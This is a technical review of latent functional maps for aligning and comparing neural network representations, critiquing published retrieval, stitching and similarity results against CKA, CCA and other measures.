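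The label version needs labels for the graph points in both spaces, and two simpler methods could use the same labels. The first averages the activations of each class in both spaces and fits an orthogonal map to the paired averages. There would be 100 pairs for CIFAR100 with fine labels and 10 for MNIST. The second skips stitching and trains a new classifier on the first encoder's labelled activations. Fumero and colleagues compare the label version only with maps fitted to anchors. Without these two baselines, its good results show that labels are enough to align the encoders for classification, but not that the functional map is needed.

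### Photographs and captions

Sarkar chose a much harder pair of spaces, those of DINOv2 and the sentence model MiniLM. The 1,000 photographs come from Flickr30k, where each photograph has five English captions. The average of the five caption vectors represents the text for each photograph. All results come from a single random choice of anchors.

The table gives recall at 1 from photographs to captions, in percent. Chance is 0.1%.

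| Method | 20 anchors | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional map | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.1 | 12.1 | 55.5 |
| Relative representations | 3.4 | 13.4 | 26.6 |

The methods rank in the same order when matching captions to photographs, scoring 6.1%, 54.4% and 26.7% with 500 anchors. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image–text pairs, reaches 79.5% from photographs to captions. Procrustes alignment did this well even though Sarkar kept only 384 of DINOv2's 768 coordinates to make the two models' widths equal.

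These scores probably overstate how well the methods match new photographs. Sarkar scores all 1,000 pairs and does not mention leaving out the anchors. A method that ranked every anchor correctly and the rest at random would score 2.1%, 10.1% and 50.1%. Procrustes alignment scored 2.1%, 12.1% and 55.5%, so much of its apparent improvement may come from the pairs used to fit it.

The functional map still loses under the assumptions most favourable to it. These are that all its correct answers were on new photographs, and that its competitors got every anchor right, which leaves them the fewest possible correct answers on new ones. With 500 anchors, the functional map would then match 8.6% of the new photographs, against 11% for Procrustes alignment. With 100 anchors it would match 2.4%, against 3.8% for relative representations, and with 20 it would match 0.9%, against 1.4%. Procrustes alignment's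 twelvefold lead at 500 anchors and fivefold lead at 100 are much less certain, and at 100 it might not lead the functional map at all on new photographs.

When fitted to 500 anchors, the functional map ranked only 43 photographs correctly in total, anchors included, so it failed on more than 90% of the pairs used to fit it.

### The "spectral complexity-orientation gap"

Sarkar explains the poor retrieval by what the paper calls a *spectral complexity-orientation gap*. On this account, the two models have similar amounts of coarse and fine structure, but the functions that describe it do not correspond. Three measurements support the claim:

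- The *spectral distance* is 0.043. It divides each model's 50 eigenvalues by the largest one and takes the root-mean-square difference between the two lists.
- The *diagonal dominance* of C is below 0.05. It is the share of each row's squared length that lies on the diagonal, averaged over the rows.
- The *orthogonality error* is 70.15. It measures the size of CᵀC − I, which is zero for an orthogonal matrix.

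The spectral distance of 0.043 shows that the two lists of eigenvalues are similar, with the largest relative differences (up to 30%) among the first ten. But eigenvalues do not depend on how the points are paired, so assigning the captions to the photographs at random would leave the distance unchanged. Two graphs with 1,000 nodes and 15 neighbours per node may have similar eigenvalues whatever they represent, and Sarkar concedes that the graph construction may account for part of the similarity. The comparison lacks a control, such as the spectral distance between these photographs and unrelated sentences. If that distance were also around 0.04, the similarity would not be evidence of shared content.

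Diagonal dominance has a chance level of 1/50, or 0.02, because a row pointing in a random direction has on average a fiftieth of its squared length in each entry. The reported figure is an upper limit, so the true value could be anywhere from no alignment to two and a half times chance. Mixing between eigenvectors with close eigenvalues can also move weight off the diagonal, as the circle of months showed. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even a row spread evenly over 15 neighbouring functions would have 0.067 on the diagonal, which is above the reported limit. Either the functions correspond poorly or the estimate of C is poor.

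The orthogonality error points to the estimate. When C comes from the true pairing, none of its singular values sᵢ can exceed 1, so

$$\|C^{\top}C-I\|_F=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{50}(1-s_i^2)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\le\sqrt{50}\approx 7.1.$$

The value could not exceed 7.1 even for two models with nothing in common, but the reported value is ten times that. The formula in Sarkar's paper also divides by the number of eigenvectors, which would lower the maximum to 0.14 and make the reported value about 500 times too large. The largest singular value of the estimated C must be between 3.3 and 8.4 without the division, or between 22 and 59 with it. The estimated map therefore makes some functions several times longer, which no pairing of points can do.

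Sarkar's setup makes an oversized C likely. The measurements use 50 anchors and 50 eigenvectors, so each row of C has 50 unknowns and 50 equations from the descriptors. The linear map between word embeddings also collapsed when the numbers of unknowns and equations were equal. The penalties on C add equations, but they were evidently too weak to keep its entries small. An oversized C still requires some mismatch between the two spaces, because descriptors that matched perfectly would fit an orthogonal C. However, a slight mismatch can be enough if the descriptors barely vary along some direction.

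An oversized C would also explain why recall depended on direction in the test of different basis sizes. With 50 eigenvectors and no ZoomOut, recall was 2.2% from photographs to captions but only 0.1% from captions to photographs. Sarkar suggests that noise in the higher frequencies caused this difference. But if C makes the coefficient vectors of photographs much longer than those of captions, the photograph nearest to any caption is usually the one with the shortest vector, regardless of the caption. Ranking captions for a given photograph suffers less because the photograph's length is the same for every candidate. ZoomOut removes the stretching by making C orthogonal, and the two directions then gave similar scores (2.2% and 1.9% with 100 anchors). The value of 70.15 presumably describes C before ZoomOut, since an orthogonal matrix has zero error.

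Sarkar could have tested the gap directly by computing C from all 1,000 true pairs. Small singular values in that map would mean that the two sets of slow functions really differ, while large ones would mean that the functions correspond and the estimate is at fault. The same map would also show the best retrieval possible with 50 eigenvectors.

Sarkar argues that the gap comes from the representations because more anchors, other basis sizes and a second text encoder did not close it. But all these runs used the same estimation method. At 50 anchors, recall was 1.0% with the second encoder, mpnet, and 1.7% with MiniLM. Sarkar also says that the Laplacian penalty harms retrieval, but reports no run without it.

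### Tests by other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the word or bird tests. The closest work is a comparison in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026), which proposes a rival method called HGA. HGA scales all activations to unit length and, without using any pairs, searches for the rotation that brings the two clouds of points closest together. The search starts with a loose definition of "close" and gradually tightens it.

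Pairs of identical networks were trained and then stitched using 1,024 samples. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column uses all 1,024 true pairs.

| Dataset | Chance | LFM, no anchors | HGA, no anchors | Orthogonal map, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 27.7 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19.6 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1.4 | 31.2 | 34.5 |

HGA had an advantage in this comparison because it had 50 restarts on each dataset and kept the one with the best value of its own objective, while the LFM figures are averages over three runs and vary widely (by 14 points on MNIST). Narayanaswamy and colleagues do not report their LFM settings. They also call HGA unstable and say that a decent alignment takes about an hour. Still, the poor LFM scores are consistent with its inventors' 2024 statement that the version without any supervision needed more work.

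HGA's scores show that a rotation can be found from unpaired points alone, at least between identical networks on simple images. In the word test, a linear baseline that used the 2,000 graph words might therefore have scored much higher than the 0.01 of the orthogonal map with five anchors.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also matched English to French words in FastText embeddings, using 100 anchors. LFM ranked the right translation first for "dog" and "house", which were anchors. Of the four other words they show, LFM ranked the right translation fourth for "forest" and outside the first ten for "bird", "horse" and "flower". HGA ranked the right translation in the first ten every time, but first only for "forest".

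This looks very different from an MRR of 0.99 with five anchors. Two languages differ more than two embeddings of English do, and two separately chosen lists of common words may not contain each other's translations. The example therefore fits the idea that LFM benefited from having the same words in both graphs. But six words are weak evidence, especially when the inventors of a competing method chose them as an illustration.

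Functional maps have helped modestly in a related task, matching the nodes of two social networks. *Graph Alignment via Dual-Pass Spectral Encoding and Latent Space Communication* reports that removing the functional map from its model lowers the share of correct first matches by 3.96 percentage points on one dataset. That model learns its node representations during training, so the result is weak evidence of how well functional maps would work on neural networks that are already trained.

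### Why the two main studies disagree

The studies by Fumero and colleagues and Sarkar differ in nearly every setting.

| | Fumero and colleagues, words | Fumero and colleagues, images | Sarkar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | two English word embeddings | two image encoders | an image encoder and a sentence encoder |
| Points per graph | 2,000 | 3,000 (stitching) | 1,000 |
| Neighbours per point | 300 | 300 | 15 |
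| Usual distance | angle | angle | straight line |
| Descriptors | distances to anchors | distances to anchors, or labels | smooth bumps around anchors |
| Descriptor penalty | yes | yes | no |
| Last step | orthogonal map on the activations | orthogonal map on the activations | matching in spectral coordinates |

The difference in modality is probably the most important. In both of Fumero and colleagues' retrieval tests, the functional map's best score was about the same as an orthogonal map's with enough anchors (0.99 and 0.97 for words, 0.34 and 0.33 for birds). Between photographs and captions, an orthogonal map fitted to 500 anchors may match only about a tenth of new photographs to their captions. The functional map therefore did best where an orthogonal map already fits well, and the two graphs should also be most alike there.

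The last step, an orthogonal fit, could also matter. It averages over all the estimated pairs, so it can tolerate many wrong ones, and it recovers the detail that truncation removed. In the word test, it raised the MRR from 0.85 to 0.99. Sarkar ranks captions in the truncated coordinates, without this fit. Adding it would be easy, but it could help only if enough of the estimated pairs were right.

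Distance from an anchor provides more information than a narrow bump because it varies across the whole graph, while the bump is nearly zero except near its anchor. Representing narrow bumps also requires fast-varying functions, which truncation discards. Sarkar also leaves out the descriptor penalty, so the estimate of C uses much less information for the same number of anchors.

The number of neighbours and the distance could affect the results in either direction, but neither study varied the number of neighbours in its matching tests. The number of candidates cannot explain the disagreement, because the word test had many more candidates than the caption test and still gave far better results.

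Running each study's method on the other's data would separate the effect of the data from that of the method. Sarkar came close to this in a test of composition, estimating a map from DINOv2 to MiniLM and another from MiniLM to mpnet, with 20 anchors for each, and multiplying them. The product matched 0.3% of photographs to their captions, while a direct map from DINOv2 to mpnet matched 1.3%. MiniLM and mpnet both encode English sentences, so this pair is much more like the word embeddings than the pairing of photographs and captions is. Sarkar does not report a separate score for the map between them. A high score would have suggested that the low accuracy was mostly due to the change of modality, and a low score that it was mostly due to the method.

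## Reading similarity off the map

Besides using C to match points, Fumero and colleagues compute a single number from it, the *LFM similarity*, as a measure of how alike two representation spaces are:

$$\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)=1-\frac{\|\mathrm{off}(C^{\top}C)\|_F^2}{\|C^{\top}C\|_F^2}.$$

Here off(·) sets the diagonal of a matrix to zero and keeps the other entries. Entry (i, j) of CᵀC is the dot product of X's i-th and j-th basis functions after C maps them to Y. The score is therefore 1 when the mapped functions are all perpendicular. With k basis functions, the lowest possible score is 1/k, which occurs when C maps them all to the same function.

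The formula is based on the theorem that an isometry gives an orthogonal C. CᵀC is then the identity, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero, so the score is 1. Any other area-preserving map also scores 1, so a score of 1 does not prove that the map is an isometry.

The score also checks only part of what makes a matrix orthogonal. The columns must be perpendicular and have length 1, but the score ignores their lengths as long as they are perpendicular. One advantage is that an error in the overall scale of C doesn't change the score. The disadvantages are more serious, but they don't show up in either of the two tests Fumero and colleagues ran.

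### Finding the corresponding layer

The first test, from Kornblith and colleagues, compares two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds. For each layer of one network, a good similarity measure should give its highest score to the same layer of the other. In tests on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, while mean squared CCA did so 10.6% of the time. Guessing among the nine layers, excluding the final outputs, would be right 11% of the time.

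Fumero and colleagues repeated the test with ten networks of their own. The LFM similarity was right 99.8% of the time, CKA 99.6% and CCA 41.4%. CCA did better than in 2019 because they first averaged each channel over all positions in the image. An early layer with 16 channels outputs 16,384 numbers per image before averaging, and CCA is unreliable for such wide layers.

The LFM similarity therefore passes the test, but its lead over CKA is tiny. Ten networks with nine layers each give 810 searches, so the two percentages correspond to two errors for LFM and three for CKA. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether C was computed from the full pairing of images, which CKA uses, or from a few anchors.

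The test is also fairly weak, because only the order of the scores counts. A measure that gave 0.91 to the right layer and 0.90 to all the others would pass perfectly. The result depends on the architecture too. When Kornblith and colleagues ran the test on transformers, every measure did clearly better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best.

Fumero and colleagues see it as an advantage that their scores spread less to neighbouring layers than CKA's do. A narrow spread helps to identify layers, but it isn't always more accurate. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, CKA gave high similarity between the last layer and more than half of the others. This wide spread was correct, because the later layers added nothing. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this by training classifiers on each layer, whose accuracy stopped rising before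 the halfway point of the network.

### Moving one class

The second test follows one that Davari and colleagues published in 2022 to show a weakness of CKA. Fumero and colleagues took the activations just before the classifier of a CIFAR-10 network and fitted a flat boundary between one class and the other nine. They then shifted all of that class's activations by the same vector, perpendicular to the boundary, so that a linear classifier could still separate the class from the rest. They compared the original activations with the shifted ones for increasingly long shifts.

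CKA fell steadily as the shift grew. The 2024 paper describes the LFM similarity as stable at high values, and Maiorca later reported that it dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78.

A simplified case shows why CKA reacts so strongly. Suppose there are ten equally large, very tight classes whose centres are all the same distance apart, and one class moves away in a new direction. When it has moved by the distance between two centres, CKA is 0.90. At five times that distance, CKA is 0.39, and it approaches 1/3 as the shift grows. Linear CKA weights directions by their variance, so the direction in which the class moved eventually outweighs all the others.

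A nearest-neighbour graph responds to far fewer changes. Moving every image in a class by the same vector changes only the straight-line distances between that class and the other images. If no edges connect the two groups, the graph stays the same. In the simplified case, the LFM similarity would be 1 however far the class moved, provided that each image has fewer neighbours than there are other images in its class.

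The initial drop to 0.78 probably comes from edges that did cross between classes. If the graph had the usual 3,000 images and 300 neighbours, each image would have about 299 classmates, so at least one neighbour would have to come from another class. Images near a boundary would have many more. A small shift removes most of these edges, leaving little for a larger shift to change. The choice of distance may also contribute, because adding the same vector to every image in a class changes the angles between them. The order of those angles stabilises as the shift grows, which would also produce a drop followed by a plateau.

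### Locating the moved class

Fumero and colleagues also wanted to see where the two spaces differ. They coloured each image by its value under the leading singular component of C, which is the function on X that C stretches the most. The large values fell on the class that had moved. They interpreted the colouring as showing where distortion occurs. This interpretation works on 3D surfaces, where C stretches functions concentrated in a region whose area is enlarged by the map between them.

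That interpretation does not apply directly to a sample of activations. If C comes from the true one-to-one pairing, none of its singular values exceeds 1, so the leading component is the function that C preserves best. For the swapped photographs with k = 2, that component is the constant function, and the distortion is in the second, whose singular value is 0.707. The moved class might stand out simply because it forms a tight group in both spaces, which makes its label smooth on both graphs, so C preserves it well.

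The component can have another explanation if C comes from ZoomOut's estimated matches. Several points of Y may then match the same point of X, and C stretches functions concentrated on such points. The coloured images would show where many points share a match, which could well happen in the moved class. Two more runs, one with no class moved and one with a different class moved, would help distinguish these explanations. If the same class stood out every time, the shift would not explain the plot.

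### Should a measure ignore the shift?

Fumero and colleagues argue that it should, because a linear classifier trained on the moved activations can separate that class as well as before. *Contravariance Theory* gives a more general reason to distrust a fall in CKA. It proves that two networks can compute the same function, and align exactly by the weaker of its two criteria, while their linear CKA is arbitrarily close to zero. The paper also shows that a high CKA implies high similarity by two other linear measures, one of them a version of Procrustes alignment. A high CKA is therefore good evidence of similarity, but a low one may reflect only a change of scale in a few directions.

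The shift can matter because distances between groups can be informative. Kornblith and colleagues point out that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large-scale directions, and that distances dominated by these directions are useful, for example in image style transfer. If a model places cats near dogs and far from trucks, moving the cats far beyond the trucks leaves every cat's neighbours unchanged, but the cats are no longer closer to dogs than to trucks. This change matters when comparing how two models relate their classes. A frozen classifier may also give different outputs for the moved activations, even if a newly trained one would do just as well.

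Ignoring the shift is reasonable if the only question is whether a new classifier could use the activations, but the graph is not a reliable guide to that question either. Stretching the colour neuron tenfold changed the graph, though a linear classifier can compensate for the stretch. Rolling up the flat strip barely changes the graph, yet a linear classifier that could separate the two ends of the strip before may no longer be able to. The class-shift test happens to use a change that both the graph and a new linear classifier can tolerate. The stability in that test comes more from the graph than from the formula, so any measure built on neighbour lists, such as the share of neighbours that two spaces have in common, should be similarly stable.

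### Small matrices that mislead the score

The formula can give a score of 1 even when C loses some functions. Suppose C has a single non-zero entry, so that one function has a counterpart and the others have none. Then CᵀC also has a single non-zero entry, on its diagonal, and the score is 1. Every diagonal C scores 1, whatever the sizes of its entries. The swapped photographs with k = 2 also score 1, although C loses half of the second function.

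The score can also depend on the direction of comparison. Take

$$C=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{\top}C=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad CC^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

From X to Y, half of the squared size of CᵀC is off the diagonal, so the score is 0.5. The map from Y to X is the transpose of C, and its score is 1. The two spaces share exactly one function, like a pair whose C has a single entry of 1. The only difference is that the shared function is a basis function of Y but an equal mixture of two basis functions of X. Rotating the basis of X by 45°, which can happen when two eigenvalues are close, would raise the score from 0.5 to 1 without changing the spaces.

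With larger matrices, even unrelated spaces can score close to 1. For example, two graphs of 3,000 inputs might have spectral bases that both contain the constant function, while the other 49 functions in each are unrelated, as if drawn at random. C then has a 1 in one corner and entries of about 0.02 elsewhere. The corner dominates CᵀC, so the expected score is about 0.99. Dropping the constant function from both bases lowers the score for unrelated spaces to about one half.

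If the two sets of 49 functions are instead drawn at random from a common 98-dimensional space, they share about half of their structure, and the score with the constant function included is about 0.69. So the half-related spaces look much less similar than the unrelated ones. The layer test could not reveal this problem because layers trained on the same task and given the same images are never unrelated.

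Low scores are hard to interpret too. In the MNIST noise test, the score broadly followed retrieval performance, but it fell to about 0.5 at a noise level where retrieval MRR was still 0.99.

### The claim that the score is a distance

Fumero and colleagues say they prove their measure is a proper distance, which would make it safe to compare values across a collection of spaces. The distance between a space and itself must be zero, but the similarity is 1, so the claim only makes sense for 1 − sim. A distance must also be the same in both directions and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from X to Z can't be longer than going through Y. The 2-by-2 example shows that the score can differ between directions.

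The proof avoids this problem by replacing CᵀC with Φ_XᵀΦ_Y, which is the functional map itself. The new quantity measures how much of the map lies on its diagonal. To prove the triangle inequality, it also assumes that the bases contain all n eigenvectors. Under that assumption, C is orthogonal for every one-to-one pairing, so the original score is 1 for every pair of spaces.

Even the replacement quantity violates the triangle inequality. Three bases of a plane, rotated by 0°, 30° and 60°, give a counterexample. For two bases at an angle θ, the share of squared size on the diagonal is cos²θ, so the similarity is 0.75 between the first and second bases, 0.75 between the second and third, and 0.25 between the first and third. The triangle inequality requires the last value to be at least 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The error in the proof is in its final step, which relies on the fact that the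 diagonal of a matrix is never larger than the whole matrix. This fact doesn't imply the inequality. Maiorca's thesis gives the same formula without claiming that it is a distance.

### Singular values and subspace overlap

When C comes from the true pairing, its largest singular value is the greatest dot product between a function of length 1 in the span of X's spectral basis, after reordering, and one in the span of Y's. This is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two spans. The second singular value is the same quantity for functions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. A value of 1 means that both bases can represent the same function exactly. A value of 0.9 means that the angle is 26° and that projecting the function onto the other basis keeps 81% of its squared length.

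Each singular value also comes with a pair of functions, one on each space. Sorting the inputs by the values of these functions can show what the two spaces share, such as a distinction between animals and vehicles. Unlike the LFM similarity, the singular values do not change when eigenvectors rotate within the basis, and they are the same in both directions.

Averaging their squares gives the *subspace overlap*:

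$$\mathrm{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i^2=\frac{\|C\|_F^2}{k}.$$

The formula has the same form as mean squared CCA but uses spectral bases instead of the spans of the neurons. It equals 1 only if the two bases span the same functions, and 0 only if every function in one is perpendicular to every function in the other.

For unrelated spaces, the overlap is close to k/n. Each of the k² entries of C is a dot product of two unit vectors, and for random vectors in n dimensions its expected square is 1/n. Summing the squares and dividing by k gives k/n. With 50 eigenvectors, this is 1.7% for 3,000 inputs and 5% for 1,000. If all the basis functions have mean zero (which excludes the constant function), randomly shuffling the pairing gives an expected overlap of exactly k/(n − 1), regardless of the graphs' structure. Shuffling many times also shows how much the overlap varies by chance.

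| Case | LFM similarity, X to Y | LFM similarity, Y to X | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C has a single entry of 1 (k = 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The same shared function, with X's basis rotated by 45° | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Swapped photographs (k = 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated apart from the constant function (k = 50, n = 3,000) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| About half of the structure shared (k = 50) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
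| Identical spans | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Overlap also supplies the distance that the appendix was looking for. If both samples list the inputs in the same order,

$$\|\Phi_X\Phi_X^{\top}-\Phi_Y\Phi_Y^{\top}\|_F^2=2k\,(1-\mathrm{overlap}),$$

so the square root of 1 − overlap is proportional to an ordinary distance between two matrices. It is therefore symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, for any fixed k.

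The overlap is an average, so it can hide important differences. With 50 eigenvectors, an overlap of 0.2 could mean that ten functions match perfectly and forty have no counterpart, or that all fifty are 63° away from their nearest match. Kornblith and colleagues found something like the first pattern in ordinary activations. In the last layer before the output, two of their CIFAR-10 networks with different random seeds shared about ten main directions out of 64, the same as the number of classes. Listing all the singular values would reveal such a pattern and takes no more work than computing the average.

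These readings of the singular values and the overlap hold only if C comes from the true pairing, because estimating or refining C can change its singular values.

### Shape-difference operators

The singular values describe which functions fit in both bases, but they say little about how smooth each function is on the two graphs. Rustamov, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2013) developed a way to compare this on 3D shapes in *Map-Based Exploration of Intrinsic Shape Differences and Variability*. They turn a functional map into two matrices, called shape-difference operators:

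$$V=C^{\top}C,\qquad R=\Lambda_X^{-1}\,C^{\top}\Lambda_Y\,C.$$

The *area operator* V compares dot products of functions before and after the map. On surfaces, it is the identity exactly when the map preserves area. The *conformal operator* R compares dot products of the functions' slopes, and on surfaces it is the identity exactly when the map preserves angles. A map between surfaces that preserves both area and angles is an isometry. The constant function has eigenvalue 0, so it has to be removed before computing R.

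The LFM similarity therefore summarizes the area operator. For samples of activations, this is the less useful of the two operators, because V is always the identity in the complete basis and in a truncated basis reflects only what truncation has removed.

The conformal operator does respond to differences between graphs. Using the unnormalised Laplacians L = D − W of two connected graphs, and all the eigenvectors, its eigenvalues μ and the corresponding functions f solve

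$$P^{\top}L_YP\,f=\mu\,L_X f.$$

Multiplying both sides by fᵀ shows that μ is the sum of squared differences of f on Y's graph divided by the same sum on X's graph. A function with μ = 4 is four times as rough on Y as on X. If every μ is 1, the two graphs are identical.

Comparing the photographs in the orders 1–2–3–4 and 1–3–2–4 gives the ratios 3.73, 1 and 0.27. The function with ratio 3.73 has the values −0.87, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.87 on photographs 1 to 4, so it increases smoothly along the first path but jumps back and forth along the second. The function with ratio 0.27 changes smoothly along the second path instead. The function with ratio 1 separates the two end photographs from the two middle ones, and swapping photographs 2 and 3 does not change that separation. The operator therefore shows which functions the swap affects and by how much, although the LFM similarity is 1.

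Truncation can reverse these results. The second eigenvector of the first path is 3.41 times as rough on the second path, but with k = 2 the formula for R gives a ratio of 0.5, because the truncated C has dropped the rough part of the function. If the pairing is known, it is safer to reorder each function and measure its roughness directly on Y's full graph.

In the class-shift test, the label of the moved class would have a ratio below 1, because moving the class away removes edges between it and the other images. If the total weight of those edges fell by 90%, the ratio would be 0.1. Fumero and colleagues did not compute the conformal operator, but it would make their search for the moved class well defined, because small ratios mark groups that have become more isolated and large ratios mark groups that have mixed with the images around them.

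## When functional maps and linear measures disagree

If two layers process the same inputs, the functional map between them is a linear comparison in new coordinates. Each graph replaces the activations of input i with k numbers, the values of the k basis functions at that input (row i of Φ_X). The basis functions are perpendicular and have length 1, so they can serve as Q_X and Q_Y in the formula for CCA. If they also have mean zero,

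$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}(\Phi_X,\Phi_Y)=\frac{\|\Phi_Y^{\top}\Phi_X\|_F^2}{k}=\frac{\|C\|_F^2}{k}=\mathrm{overlap}(X,Y).$$

Subspace overlap is therefore the mean squared CCA correlation between the two spectral bases. This identity is exact for the non-constant eigenvectors of D − W on a connected graph, because they have mean zero. Those of the normalised Laplacian usually don't, so the identity is exact only after subtracting their means and making the columns orthogonal again. Linear CKA gives the same number on these coordinates because all the basis functions have equal variance.

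The step from activations to basis functions is the only non-linear part of the comparison, so when subspace overlap disagrees with CCA on the raw activations, the cause must be the graphs or the choice of k.

### A line and an arc

Suppose one layer spaces its inputs evenly along a straight line. Another spaces the same inputs evenly, in the same order, along a 300° arc of a circle, leaving a 60° gap between the ends. If every point's nearest neighbours lie less than 60° away along the arc, both layers have the same neighbour lists. With unweighted edges the graphs are identical, so C is the identity (up to signs) and the overlap is 1 for every k.

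Linear measures give lower scores. Let t be the angle from the middle of the arc, in radians. The line has one neuron, t, and the arc has two, cos t and sin t. For a dense sample, t has variance 2.285, sin t has 0.583 and cos t has 0.381. The covariance of t with sin t is 1.057, and with cos t it is zero, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1.057^2}{2.285\sqrt{0.583^2+0.381^2}}\approx0.70,\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1.057^2}{2.285\times0.583}\approx0.84.$$

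Bending the line further into a 350° arc lowers CKA to 0.48 and CCA to 0.66. The overlap stays at 1 if neighbours lie within 10° of each other. Once the gap between the arc's two ends is as small as the spacing between points, an edge joins the ends, the graph becomes a ring, and the overlap of the first two non-constant functions drops from 1 to 0.86.

The lower linear scores reflect a real difference between the two layers. Both arrange their inputs in the same order, but a linear classifier can extract different information from each. A straight cut through the arc can separate the inputs near its ends from those in the middle, but no single threshold on the line can do this.

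### A stretched rectangle

A linear change alone can produce the opposite disagreement. Suppose the activations in one layer evenly fill a rectangle three units long and one unit wide. A second layer divides the first neuron's output by three and multiplies the second neuron's by three, so its activations fill a rectangle one unit long and three wide. CCA is 1 because the change is invertible and linear. Linear CKA is 0.22 because the direction with the most variance in one layer has the least in the other.

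The slowest-varying functions on a rectangle are waves along its long side. In the first layer, the first two non-constant functions are half a wave and a full wave along the first neuron. In the second layer, they are the same waves along the second neuron. The two neurons vary independently and each wave averages to zero, so the first layer's waves are perpendicular to the second layer's. C is therefore zero, although a linear layer could convert either set of activations exactly into the other.

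Using more basis functions weakens this result. Each basis function is a product of two waves, with m half-waves along the first neuron and n along the second. The first layer's basis contains the k functions with the smallest m² + 9n², and the second layer's contains the k with the smallest 9m² + n². With k = 50, including the constant function, 24 functions occur in both bases and the overlap is 0.48. As k grows, the overlap approaches 0.41.

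The stretch affects both the CKA score and the functional map, but not the CCA score. Whether measures agree depends on which changes leave their scores the same, so classifying them as linear or non-linear does not predict agreement.

The functional map can also show differences between two layers when their CKA is high. If CKA is exactly 1, all distances in the two layers are proportional, so a graph built on straight-line distance is the same for both and the overlap is 1. If CKA is only close to 1, the overlap can be much lower. For example, suppose 3,000 inputs form ten tight, well-separated classes. The class centres are in the same places in both layers, but the arrangement within each class is unrelated. The class centres account for nearly all the variance, so CKA is close to 1. If edges join only inputs of the same class, ten of 50 basis functions describe the classes and match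 perfectly. The other 40 describe the arrangement within classes and match only by chance, so the overlap is about 0.21.

| Pair of layers | Mean squared CCA | Linear CKA | Subspace overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line and 300° arc | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Stretched rectangle, first two non-constant functions | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Stretched rectangle, 50 functions | 1 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Same ten tight classes, unrelated arrangement within them, 50 functions | depends on the activations | close to 1 | 0.21 |

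A high overlap does not imply a high CCA or CKA, and a high CCA or a nearly perfect CKA does not imply a high overlap.

### Other non-linear measures

Functional maps are one of several ways to compare curved sets of activations, and some of the others are simpler.

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | the slow functions on two graphs | all pairs |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | which inputs are close to each other | all pairs |
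| Representation topology divergence (RTD) | how clusters merge as the distance threshold rises | all pairs |
| Heat-trace distance (IMD) | the eigenvalues of two graphs | no pairs |
| Relative geodesic representations | distances to anchors, measured through a decoder | some pairs and a decoder for each model |

Mutual nearest neighbours is the average share of an input's h nearest neighbours that the two spaces have in common. Its chance level is h/(n − 1). For the line and the arc it is 1, like the overlap. For the rectangle it is about 0.41 in a dense sample, because the stretch turns a small round neighbourhood into an ellipse nine times as long as it is wide, and the two shapes share 41% of their area. As k grows, the overlap approaches this value too. A functional map also identifies which functions the two spaces share, but if only a similarity score is needed, mutual nearest neighbours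 provides one without eigenvectors.

Barannikov and colleagues introduced RTD in 2022. It tracks how separate groups of points connect as the distance threshold rises and adds up the differences between the two spaces. It uses distances at every scale, so it can reflect how far apart two clusters are even when a nearest-neighbour graph has no edge between them.

IMD, which Tsitsulin and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from the same kind of graph as a functional map but keeps only the eigenvalues. It compares the *heat trace* of the two graphs,

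$$\sum_j e^{-\lambda_j\tau},$$

over a range of times τ. This is the heat kernel signature summed over all inputs. IMD needs no pairs, so it can compare models that have processed entirely different inputs. The disadvantage is that it cannot detect how the inputs correspond. A rectangle three units by one has the same shape as one that is one by three, so the heat traces of the two layers in the example match and their IMD is zero, even though C is zero for their first two non-constant functions.

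### Equal spectra, different shapes

Equal eigenvalues don't prove that two shapes are the same, even when the pairing is irrelevant. Mark Kac asked in 1966 whether one could "hear the shape of a drum", that is, work out its outline from its frequencies, which are determined by the eigenvalues of its Laplacian. Gordon, Webb and Wolpert showed in 1992 that the answer is no by finding two differently shaped polygons that are *isospectral*, meaning they have the same eigenvalues.

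Four photographs are enough to show the same thing on graphs. In one layer, photograph 1 is joined to each of the other three, which have no edges between them. In the other layer, the four photographs form a ring. All edges have weight 1. The normalised Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2 in both layers, so their heat traces agree at every time. But no pairing of the photographs makes the graphs match, because one has three edges and the other has four.

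Similar spectra are therefore necessary for an isometry but not sufficient, which is another reason to discount the similar eigenvalues Sarkar found for photographs and captions. Different spectra are more informative because they rule out an exact match between the two graphs under any pairing.

### Distances measured through a decoder

Relative geodesic representations use the pullback distances of Yu and colleagues, which are unaffected by any change that the decoder undoes. If each layer's decoder undoes the stretch of the rectangle, the method agrees with CCA and disagrees with CKA and the functional map.

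Yu and colleagues tested their straight-line approximation on 100 images in each of two autoencoders. They compared the energy of the straight path between two images, which is closely related to its squared length, with the energy of the shortest path. The ranking of image pairs was almost identical under both, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99. The approximation may fail far from the training data, where the space can be more curved.

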